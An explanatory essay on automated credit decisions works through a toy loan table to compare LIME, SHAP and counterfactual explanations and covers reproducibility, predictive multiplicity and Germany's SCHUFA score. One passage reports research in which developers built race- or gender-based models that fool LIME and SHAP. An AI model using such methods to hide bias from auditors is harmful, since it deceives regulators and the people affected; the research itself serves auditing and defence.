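# Explaining, reproducing and justifying an automated decision

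## A refused loan and what can be asked about it

An automated decision is one that a computer program makes about a person or a case, or that a member of staff makes by acting on a program's output. Many people encounter one when they apply for a loan. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) examined 24 million American mortgage applications from the six states with the most filings between 2019 and 2023. Two computer systems handled more than three quarters of the automated credit decisions in every one of those years. When such a system turns somebody down, that person, a court or a regulator may want an explanation. But a demand for an explanation can cover several requests that need different evidence, and a lender can fully answer one while leaving the others unanswered. An invented case, small enough to work out by hand, shows how these requests differ.

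A woman with a low income and high debts applies for a loan. The lender's program scores her application 20. The lender requires at least 50, so it refuses the loan.

### How the refusal came about

The program is a model, which here means that its behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data rather than on hand-written rules. Those numbers are the model's weights. The developers fit them to training data, in this case the lender's records of past loans, which show whether each borrower repaid. A feature is an item of information that the model uses about a case. The invented model has just two features, income and debt, and each can only be high or low, so there are four possible scores.

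| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 80 | 70 |
| Low income | 60 | 20 |

Four weights are enough to generate the table. Every applicant starts at 20 points, gains 50 for a high income and 40 for low debt, and loses 30 for having both. The deduction makes the two features interact, so low debt adds 40 points to a low earner's score but only 10 to a high earner's. We can take each score to be the percentage of past borrowers with that income and debt level who repaid, so fitting the model only requires counting.

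Real credit scores are developed in much the same way, but on a larger scale. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes the process. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an American bank supervisor, wrote this chapter for its examiners in 2007. A developer takes a sample of old accounts, normally at least 1,000 good and 1,000 bad, plus about 750 applicants whom the bank rejected. From what may be hundreds of characteristics, the developer picks a much smaller set that seems to predict which accounts go bad, and assigns points to each possible answer. Someone also has to decide what counts as bad. Banks differ, but for borrowers with sound credit the definition normally includes payments 90 days late or more.

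The lender refuses a loan when the applicant's score falls below a threshold, which the lender sets separately from the model. According to the FDIC, each bank chooses a threshold to suit its appetite for risk, weighing the revenue from approving more people against the extra losses they bring. Some banks have a person review applications with middling scores. If the invented lender lowered its threshold from 50 to 20, the applicant would get her loan with the same model and the same score, so part of the answer to "why was I refused?" is that someone set the threshold at 50.

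Lenders also use handwritten rules alongside their models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest Operations, an American student lender, had "knockout rules" that automatically declined applicants. Until June 2023, one of these rules allegedly rejected anyone without at least a green card before any assessment of their ability to repay. The allegations appear in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled its investigation of the company. Earnest denies them.

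Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that she scored 20. She then faces opacity, the difficulty of knowing why a system gave a particular output. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies. The first is secrecy. The FDIC warns its examiners that companies selling scoring models are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas, assumptions or program code even with the banks that buy them, and a lender may also withhold its table from applicants. Disclosure removes secrecy but does little about the second source, lack of skill, because an applicant who receives the four weights still has to know what to do with them. Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that consumers sometimes get formulas and weights with no account of how these bear on their own situation. A competent adviser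 could help with that, but may not be enough when the third source, complexity, is the problem. A table for two yes-or-no features has four cells, while a table for thirty has more than a billion. A large neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, has no table that anyone could print.

### Four questions

The applicant might begin by asking what led to this result. The answer is an explanation, which Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) define in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* as an account of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion, in terms a person can follow. They say it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases got different decisions. All three have answers for the invented loan.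 Income and debt were the only factors. A high income with the same debt would have scored 70, and low debt with the same income 60, so either change alone would have brought approval. A neighbour with equally high debts got a loan because her income is high. For models too big to tabulate, researchers compute such answers after the decision, by feature attribution (a number for each feature's share in the output) or counterfactual explanation (a statement of what would have had to differ).

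An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the decision, and a plausible explanation may not do so. American lenders must tell a refused applicant the "principal reasons", a duty that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces to 1976 legislation. At the lender Earnest, staff who declined an applicant manually chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that the menu at various times lacked reasons that had contributed to a decision, and that staff then chose another reason instead. The company later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model did not produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the application had failed, "without insight as to why the model declined the application".

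The applicant might instead ask whether the lender can get the same result again. This is reproduction, and it can mean re-running the same model on the same application, retraining a model, or following the steps by hand. An explanation does not guarantee that a decision can be reproduced. Han points out that a bank may have a faithful explanation of a mortgage refusal but lack the old system and records it would need to reconstruct the decision. A bank may also re-run a money-laundering check perfectly without finding out why the check raised an alarm.

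In one of Han's experiments, which used real credit data, a simple credit model estimated one applicant's risk at 0.5580, just over the limit of 0.55, and the verdict was "deny". After a routine refit on more data, with the code and the limits unchanged, the same applicant's estimated risk fell slightly to 0.5488 and the verdict became "refer". A lender that had kept only the newer version could not reproduce the refusal, and any explanation it drew from that version would concern the referral.

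Knowing the reasons for a decision is not the same as checking that it is correct. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, imagines a borrower whose lender cites her short credit history and her high ratio of debt to income. She knows why she was turned down but cannot verify that the lender assessed her data accurately. Reproducing a decision does not show that it is correct either. In another of Han's tests, a small language model, at a setting that removes randomness, gave the same answer and the same complete record every time for each of 32 real credit applications. It approved all 32, including 12 that an earlier model had refused. The earlier model may have been wrong about some of the 12, but a model that approves every application is not distinguishing good risks from bad ones.

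For the invented loan, "correct" could mean several things. The lender may have the applicant's debts wrong, or the program may have taken the wrong cell of the table; anyone with the records can check both. It is harder to tell whether 20 is still the right figure for people in her position, because the lender no longer lends to them and so gathers no new evidence on whether they repay. Nobody will ever know whether she herself would have repaid. Developers of real scores fill this gap with assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, which they call reject inferencing. The FDIC considers it too expensive to lend to such people merely to improve the model.

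Even if every possible check comes out in the lender's favour, the applicant can still ask whether it was right to decide this way. Answering her requires a justification, which shows that good reasons support the decision. *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* (Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) uses a medical example to show how justification differs from other accounts of a decision. Saying that a system recommended insulin is a description, and saying that the insulin lowered the patient's glucose is a causal explanation. Saying that insulin was the right prescription, because simpler treatments had failed and it was likely to preserve life, is a normative explanation. The techniques for explaining models do not by themselves provide this kind of explanation.

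Until September 2017, one of Earnest's lending models took into account the average rate of loan default at the applicant's college. A lender could accurately report that it uses such a feature, reproduce the score, and perhaps show that the feature predicts default. It would still have to answer the charge that the Attorney General's Office brought against Earnest, that the feature was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones.

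Justification does not guarantee a correct result either. In the invented figures, 20 of every hundred people like the applicant would repay, so a lender with good grounds for refusing all hundred is wrong about those 20. The grounds that would support a refusal (normative reasons) may also differ from the considerations that led the lender to refuse (motivating reasons). Górski separates the technical explanation of a credit score from the legal justification of the decision, and argues that the European right to an explanation ought to cover both.

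### Who has to answer, and to whom

A lender may have good answers to all four questions in its files even if nobody outside can demand them. Whether anybody can is a matter of accountability. In a widely used definition from the study of government, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relation between an actor, which must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

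When a loan is refused, the actor is the lender. The model cannot be the actor because machines cannot explain. Porter and colleagues remark that "an accountable system" is shorthand for people using certain techniques to explain what the system did. The forum might be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, which also answer to parliaments and audit offices, but AI ethics researchers have since adopted his definition.

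Bovens's definition of accountability is deliberately narrow. A lender that posted its table of scores on a website would be transparent, and the table might later be very useful to a forum, but publication would not amount to accountability until a particular forum scrutinised the lender's conduct. A statement that the lender was free to withhold would not count either, because the actor must be obliged, at least informally, to give one. Bovens also holds that consequences must be possible, even if the forum never imposes any, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information without commitment. "Sanctions" would be too strong a word for these consequences, because many ombudsmen secure redress without any formal power to punish, and a forum may also approve of what it finds, or reward it.

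Definitions usually pair explaining with facing consequences, but one can happen without the other. Porter and colleagues give the case of an employee who has to testify in court about a harm, although only the employer owed the victim a legal duty and so is liable. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for having caused an injury, whatever their reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a person hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages in the United States without the court considering how the manufacturer settled on the design.

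Something similar happened to Earnest. The Attorney General's Office announced the settlement in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million but denied breaking any law, so it faced consequences even though the two sides never agreed on what it had done. It also agreed to keep documentation of every algorithmic underwriting decision for four years, and to maintain a record for each applicant of the inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used that prediction.

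## Explanations computed after the decision

A lender with a large model cannot give a refused applicant a table of scores, so it usually relies on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the model has made its decision. The best-known procedures are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation. The table for our toy loan has only four cells, so we can carry out all three by hand and compare the results with the full model.

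### A simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the procedure works with any model, because it only has to run the model and never uses the weights. LIME makes many altered copies of the case in question, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each copy. A copy counts for less the more it differs from the original. LIME then fits a simple model to these results, usually a sum in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Those amounts are the explanation. If f is the original model, g the simple one and π(z) how much copy z counts, LIME chooses the g that minimises

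Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

while keeping the number of features in g small enough for a person to take in.

The toy loan has only four possible cases, so the copies can cover them all. If the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, the two cases that differ from hers in one feature have a weight of 1/2, and the case that differs in both has a weight of 1/4, the best-fitting sum starts from about 23 points and adds 40 for a high income and 30 for low debt. These amounts depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance from her case, which the user of the method chooses. If all four cases have equal weight, the amounts are 35 and 25. If the distant cases have almost no weight, the amounts approach 50 and 40, which are the true effects of changing one feature of her application.

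No sum of this kind can reproduce the whole table, because income and debt interact in it. The fit with 50 and 40 points gives the correct scores for the applicant and the two cases nearest to her, but it would give 110 points to someone with a high income and low debt, whose real score is 80. A fit around that person would give 20 points for income and 10 for debt, which would give our applicant a score of 50 and get her the loan. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) compare such a fit to a straight line, which can touch a curve at one place but cannot stay close to it everywhere.

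Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to a single case, that no simple sum describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and reporting the result with the explanation. Reporting the fit would mostly help specialists. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), approximations can be extremely useful to experts who know where they fail, and misleading to people who do not. A good local fit is also no evidence of how the model behaves on other cases. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* compares it to a snapshot of a mountain taken at a spot that happens to look flat.

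### Dividing the score among the features

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi. Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob, so she gets a lower fare. If she books, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books, the ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. The total is $20 either way. Each passenger's share is the average of what they add to the cost in the two cases, which is $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob. These shares are called Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

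In SHAP, the features correspond to the passengers and the score to the fare. The method also needs a baseline, a case or group of cases to compare the applicant with. Starting from the baseline, we switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, note how much the score changes at each step, and average each feature's changes over every possible order. The calculation below uses the 80-point applicant, who has a high income and low debt, as the baseline.

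| Order of switching | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 80 to 60: −20 | 60 to 20: −40 |
| Debt, then income | 70 to 20: −50 | 80 to 70: −10 |
| Average | −35 | −25 |

The shares add up to −60, the whole gap between 80 and 20. If the baseline is instead the 60-point applicant, who also has a low income, switching income changes nothing, and the whole gap of −40 is attributed to debt. Against the 70-point applicant, who is equally indebted, the whole gap of −50 is attributed to income. In practice the baseline is often the training data as a whole. If the four kinds of applicant were equally common, the average score would be 57.5, and the shares would be about −21 for income and −16 for debt.

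### The nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the case that would reverse the decision, and it doesn't use shares. For our applicant, either a high income (70 points) or low debt (60 points) would do this, and the two changes are equally small.

Real models have too many possible cases to check them all, so programs use shortcuts and may return a larger change than necessary. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, therefore distinguish strong counterfactuals, the nearest cases with a different decision, from weak ones, which are any cases with a different decision. "You would have got the loan with a high income and low debt" is true of our applicant, but it is only a weak counterfactual and could leave her thinking she had to change both.

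Counterfactuals explain the decision, whereas the Shapley shares in our example explain the score. If the lender raised its threshold from 50 to 65, a high income would still be enough for approval and low debt no longer would, but the Shapley shares would not change.

The results of all three methods are true of the model, as long as we say what each number refers to. Income accounts for 35 of the missing points and debt for 25 against one baseline, while debt accounts for all 40 against another. These statements look contradictory only if the baselines are omitted. A lender that would rather talk about debt than income could therefore choose a baseline that emphasizes debt without saying anything false.

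These numbers also don't measure whether the lender's rule is sound. Suppose we relabel the debt columns so that they record whether graduates of the applicant's college often default, the kind of feature that the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected to in the Earnest case. Every fit, share and counterfactual stays the same, because the calculations use only the scores.

### What an explanation rules out

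An applicant normally has to work in the opposite direction. She does not see the model, and she wants to learn something about it from the explanation. Suppose she knows that the lender uses a four-cell table but not what is in it. Her own score fills in one cell. If the lender adds that, compared with someone who has a high income and low debt, her income cost her 35 points and her debt 25, she can work out that this other person scores 80. She can also work out that the two remaining cells differ by 10. But those cells need not contain 70 and 60. They could also look like this:

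| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 80 | 40 |
| Low income | 30 | 20 |

This table gives her the same score and the same Shapley shares, but neither change alone would bring her score to 50. The explanation narrows down the possible models, but she can't use it to work out whether either change alone would be enough, which is probably what she cares about most.

Günther and colleagues turn this idea of narrowing down into a definition. They start with all the models that the recipient regards as possible and that give the known output for her case. From these, they keep only the models for which the explanation she received would also be correct. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of other cases, a model in the larger set produces a pattern of outputs that no model in the smaller set produces. Otherwise, she learns nothing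 from the explanation about how the model treats anyone else beyond what her own output already showed.

Their theorems show that the answer depends on how complicated a model the recipient has to allow for. In the table below, a gradient explanation gives how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. A decision tree is a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and its depth is the largest number of tests it can apply to one case.

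| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the gradient is bounded and cannot change faster than a fixed rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| Weak counterfactual | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |

Strong counterfactuals are informative even for the complicated models, because they guarantee that the decision is the same as the applicant's in every case closer to hers than the counterfactual is.

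The proof for gradients is simple. Altering a model within a tiny region around the applicant's case can change its gradient there without changing its outputs on any finite sample of other people. The proof for SHAP is less obvious, because Shapley shares also depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that have at least one feature value in common with the applicant's. A deep enough tree can match any finite sample and still leave room to adjust those outputs freely. SHAP remains uninformative even for additive models, where the features do not interact and SHAP correctly recovers each one's contribution, if those contributions can be arbitrarily complicated. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help.

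Günther and colleagues offer these results as support for an informal conjecture that useful local explanations can exist for every case only when the decision function is already simple. They prove one version, for tabular data, and leave text and language models to later work. Their definition covers only what a recipient can rule out for certain. They leave open what she could reasonably infer from many explanations if she had grounds to think that complicated models were improbable. The result suggests a practical remedy, which is to send further information with the explanation. If a lender using a decision tree told applicants the tree's maximum depth, a SHAP explanation or a weak counterfactual would be informative. A known limit on how fast the score can change would also make a weak counterfactual informative, if the lender reported the counterfactual's score too. A gradient explanation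 would need both that limit and a limit on how fast the gradient itself can change.

### Whether a share predicts the effect of a change

People often misread an attribution as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed. In the toy loan example, income's share is zero against the 60-point baseline, yet a high income would have added 50 points and got the loan approved.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's average output. It is linear if each feature gets the share it would get on its own when features do not interact. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients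 along a path from the baseline to the case.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the possible models include ones that behave in any given way near the case and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere, a condition that reasonably large neural networks meet. Suppose a user has only the attribution and wants to know whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Any rule for reading the attribution has two guaranteed success rates, one for models where the output rises and one for models where it falls. By the theorem, these rates cannot add up to more than 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. This is because, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both, since a model can be changed far from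 the case until it produces that attribution.

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on models trained on real data. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals. They tested how well each method's explanations predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

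They recommend running the model again with the feature changed instead. For the toy loan, this takes one run per feature. For a ten-feature model whose output cannot change faster than a known rate, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method becomes impractical for large inputs. It also requires access to the model, which applicants seldom have.

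Correlated features also make it hard to rank features by their influence on a model. If people with low incomes also tend to have high debts, one accurate model may rely mostly on income while an equally accurate one relies mostly on debt. If the lender retrains and gets the other model, a faithful ranking has to change. A ranking that stays the same misdescribes one of the models, unless it leaves the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the paper's four-line core proof.

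### Tests of the methods in use

Researchers had found practical failures before most of these theorems existed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a neural network to its answer. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what the network has learned. A map that depends on that learning should change. Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed the test. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, two variants that discard negative gradients, did not change however much of the network was random.

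Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird in the picture was still recognisable in the map after several stages of randomisation, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that the networks could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

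Later work made the verdicts on particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images were composed so that only one of several objects determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights, but that results vary with how the weights are randomised. The test is still used as a minimum requirement, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applied it to the maps of a new image classifier. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model, but not that the map is faithful.

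Methods that respond to the model can still contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On a network trained to predict criminal risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in broadly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches of a picture very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and another gradient method produced almost unrelated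 rankings of individual pixels (a correlation of 0.001).

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either gave a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know. The toy loan suggests there may be no better answer, because two methods, or one method with two baselines, can disagree when they answer different questions, and the choice then depends on what the user wants to know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. Practitioners would then face this choice less often, but methods can agree and still all be uninformative.

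These failures all arose without anyone intending to deceive. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest developer could also mislead people deliberately. Using data on defendants, communities and loan applicants, they built models that decided real cases by race alone or by gender alone. Standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in any test case. A regulator who compared the decisions for each group would still have seen the bias at once, because the models applied it to every real case. Günther and colleagues cite several later demonstrations of manipulation, along with a 2024 result that auditing local explanations after the fact is hard.

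### The case for approximate explanations

Defenders of these methods accept most of the evidence but reject the conclusion that the methods are worthless. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that science often advances through deliberate simplifications, and that people can gain real understanding from a description that is not completely true. On this view, an approximate explanation is legitimate if whoever offers it admits its limits and tests it against evidence. Oh is writing about scientific research, where somebody normally runs such tests. An applicant who has been refused can seldom test the explanation. Günther and colleagues likewise regard uninformative explanations as a more serious problem in legal settings than in debugging or exploring data.

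Approximate explanations have been most clearly successful in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages from online discussion groups concerned Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME's explanations showed that it was relying on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost exclusively in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. In another experiment, they deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw the explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

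In both examples, the explanation only has to point to a possible fault, such as reliance on the word "Posting", and need not be a reliable account of the whole model. A developer can then investigate by deleting the word and running the model again. Slack and colleagues showed, with models they built, that an explanation with nothing suspicious in it deserves much less weight. Ribeiro and colleagues found that LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered, but they had to measure this on models that used at most ten features per case, because those were the only ones for which they knew the right answer. The theory is also most encouraging for such simple models.

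Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a limit that would remain even if the methods were perfect. A faithful explanation of an accurate model does not show that the world works the way the model does, because a model can predict well from correlations that are not causal. The explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs support from other evidence. In the toy loan, low earners with low debts have repaid three times as often as low earners with high debts. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if her debts had been low, but this does not show that paying them off would make her more likely to repay a new loan.

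## Reproducing a decision: re-running, retraining and working it out by hand

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all run the lender's model on altered versions of an application. The simplest way to reproduce a decision is to run the model again on the unaltered application, which shows that the system gives this output for this input. Retraining the model shows whether the decision depended on chance during training. Working through the rule by hand shows that a person can understand it. A system can pass one test and fail another. For example, a large neural network may return the same score every time, although nobody could calculate that score by hand.

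### Re-running the model

Re-running the toy loan decision requires the applicant's income and debt as the lender recorded them, the table of scores and the threshold of 50. All of these must be as they were on the day of the decision, because a later refit can change the outcome, as it did in Han's credit experiment. Re-running a real decision also requires the model itself, the code that turns an application form into features, and any handwritten rules, so a record like the one Earnest agreed to keep for each applicant is not enough. Outsiders rarely have all this. Teachers in Houston, for example, went to court over performance scores they could not recalculate.

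A decision that relies on a large language model needs a longer record. It has to include the exact version of the model, its settings and the full text it received, with any standing instructions, documents the software looked up and results from other programs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and normally picks at random among the likely ones. This randomness alone doesn't prevent someone from reproducing the decision, because the program generates its random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. Users can also switch random sampling off, so the model always takes the token with the highest score.

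A language model's output can vary even with sampling off. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent a Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with sampling off, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight as New York City.

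The differences begin with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds the sum to 1,000, it gets 1,001. When two possible tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. Each token depends on those before it, so the rest of the text may then differ too.

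When a language model answers requests, the order of addition can change from one run to the next because of how the server groups its work. It handles requests from several users together, in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Horace He and colleagues found that the more common explanation, the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish, is seldom the cause. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so if a lender used such a service, an applicant's result could in principle depend on how many other people were using it at the same moment.

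Horace He and colleagues rewrote the relevant operations so that the sums for each request always run in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The rewritten operations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes of this kind.

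Jiayi Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the number and type of graphics chips and the batch size, again with sampling off. They proposed calculating with more digits while still storing the weights compactly. This makes a change of token much rarer but cannot rule it out.

Customers who use a model through a company's online service can use these fixes only if the company offers them, and the company may withdraw the version they used. They should therefore keep the original output. They can also run an important case several times and record how often the decision changes, since answers with different wording may still reach the same decision. Repeatability matters most when someone suspects that the log was falsified. If a regulator re-runs a logged decision and gets a different answer, the cause may be tampering or just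 a difference in server load. The mismatch is good evidence of tampering only if the system normally gives exactly the same output for the same input.

### Retraining the model

Chance also affects training. Developers use a sample of old accounts, and a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the records in random order. An auditor who has the data, the code and the random seeds can try to rebuild the same model. Success would confirm that the model came from the data the lender named. To find out whether a decision depended on chance, the auditor has to retrain the model with a different seed or sample and see whether the decision changes.

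Retraining may well change the decision, because equally accurate models trained for the same task can disagree about the same person. This is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose the toy lender can use only one feature. An income rule would approve every high earner, and a debt rule would approve everyone with low debts. The rules disagree only about high earners with high debts (say 100 people, 70% of whom repay) and low earners with low debts (say 200 people, 60% of whom repay).

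| | Good borrowers approved | Bad borrowers refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule | 70 of the 100 high earners | 80 of the 200 low earners | 150 |
| Debt rule | 120 of the 200 low earners | 30 of the 100 high earners | 150 |

The two rules are equally accurate but produce opposite decisions for all 300 people. Our applicant, who has a low income and high debts, fails both, so her refusal does not depend on which rule the lender adopted.

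Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured the effect on real data in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). In one dataset, the task was to predict which criminal defendants in Florida would be arrested again within two years. They found the most accurate simple additive model, then searched for other such models that were at most 1% less accurate. One of these gave a different prediction from the best model for more than 17% of the defendants. For 44% of all defendants, at least one of these models differed from the best one.

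These figures describe the worst case, because the researchers were looking for models that disagreed as much as possible. Ordinary retraining would usually change fewer predictions. But in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues retrained models on random resamples of the same kind of data and found that the models split almost evenly over some defendants, which made the prediction for those people close to a coin toss. Cooper and colleagues suggest training many models, taking a majority vote, and making no automatic decision when the vote is too close.

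A decision that stays the same after retraining can still be wrong, because every version of the model learns from the same records. If the lender has wrongly recorded many repaid loans as defaults, all the versions will repeat the mistake. If retraining changes the decision, the original may still be defensible, but the lender can no longer say that accuracy required it. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argued in 2022 that when several models predict equally well, developers can choose one that treats groups more equally or one that people can understand.

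Credit-scoring models are cheap to retrain many times, but doing this with the largest language models would be far too expensive, so an auditor usually has to re-run those models instead.

### Adding up a credit score

A model that a person can work through by hand is called simulatable. In 2016, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton wrote that this requires a person to be able to take the inputs and the model's weights and complete every calculation in a reasonable time. Size therefore matters as much as the type of model. Most people can add ten numbers by hand, but few would have the patience to add ten thousand.

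Germany has recently tried this on a national scale. SCHUFA is a private credit bureau with data on more than 68 million people, and banks, shops, landlords and phone companies use its scores. On 17 March 2026 it replaced a score based on about 250 data points with one based on twelve criteria, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Consumers used to see a general "Basisscore", while firms received separate scores for six economic sectors. SCHUFA says that individuals and companies now see the same score, and calls it the first completely transparent one in the world.

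The points for each criterion add up to a total between 100 and 999. SCHUFA explains the points on its website, and *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists all twelve ranges as they stood there two days after the launch. The table applies them to an invented tenant who moved eight months ago, after more than ten years at her old address.

| Criterion | Range | Her situation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
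| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years old | 49 |
| Oldest credit card | 0–81 | Five years old | 59 |
| Current address | 0–94 | Eight months | 6 |
| Newest credit line | 0–36 | None | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and cards, past year | 0–117 | One | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
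| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | Never had an instalment loan | 9 |
| Property loan or guarantee | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **741** |

According to Expatica, a guide for foreigners living in Germany, a score from 709 to 775 counts as "good" and a score of 776 or more as "outstanding". If the tenant had stayed in her old flat, she would have 63 points for her address instead of 6, and her total would be 798. The move alone therefore took her out of the "outstanding" class.

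Because the points add up, the move lowers her score by 57 points whatever the rest of her record looks like, unlike in the toy loan, where the effect of debt depended on income. A Shapley share that compared the tenant with herself before the move would also be 57 points, so here it would correctly predict the effect of the change. One event can still affect several criteria. If she took out an instalment loan with more than six years to run, she would lose 61 points for the remaining term and 9 for credit status, and possibly more for having borrowed recently.

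Anyone with the tables can also find results that look odd. A person without a credit card gets 24 points on that criterion, because SCHUFA sees no credit risk there. Someone with a new card gets no points for the first six months, then 14, and after a full year 23, which is still one fewer than someone without a card. Similarly, a person with no bank contracts gets 18 points, but someone whose first contract is a year old gets only 12.

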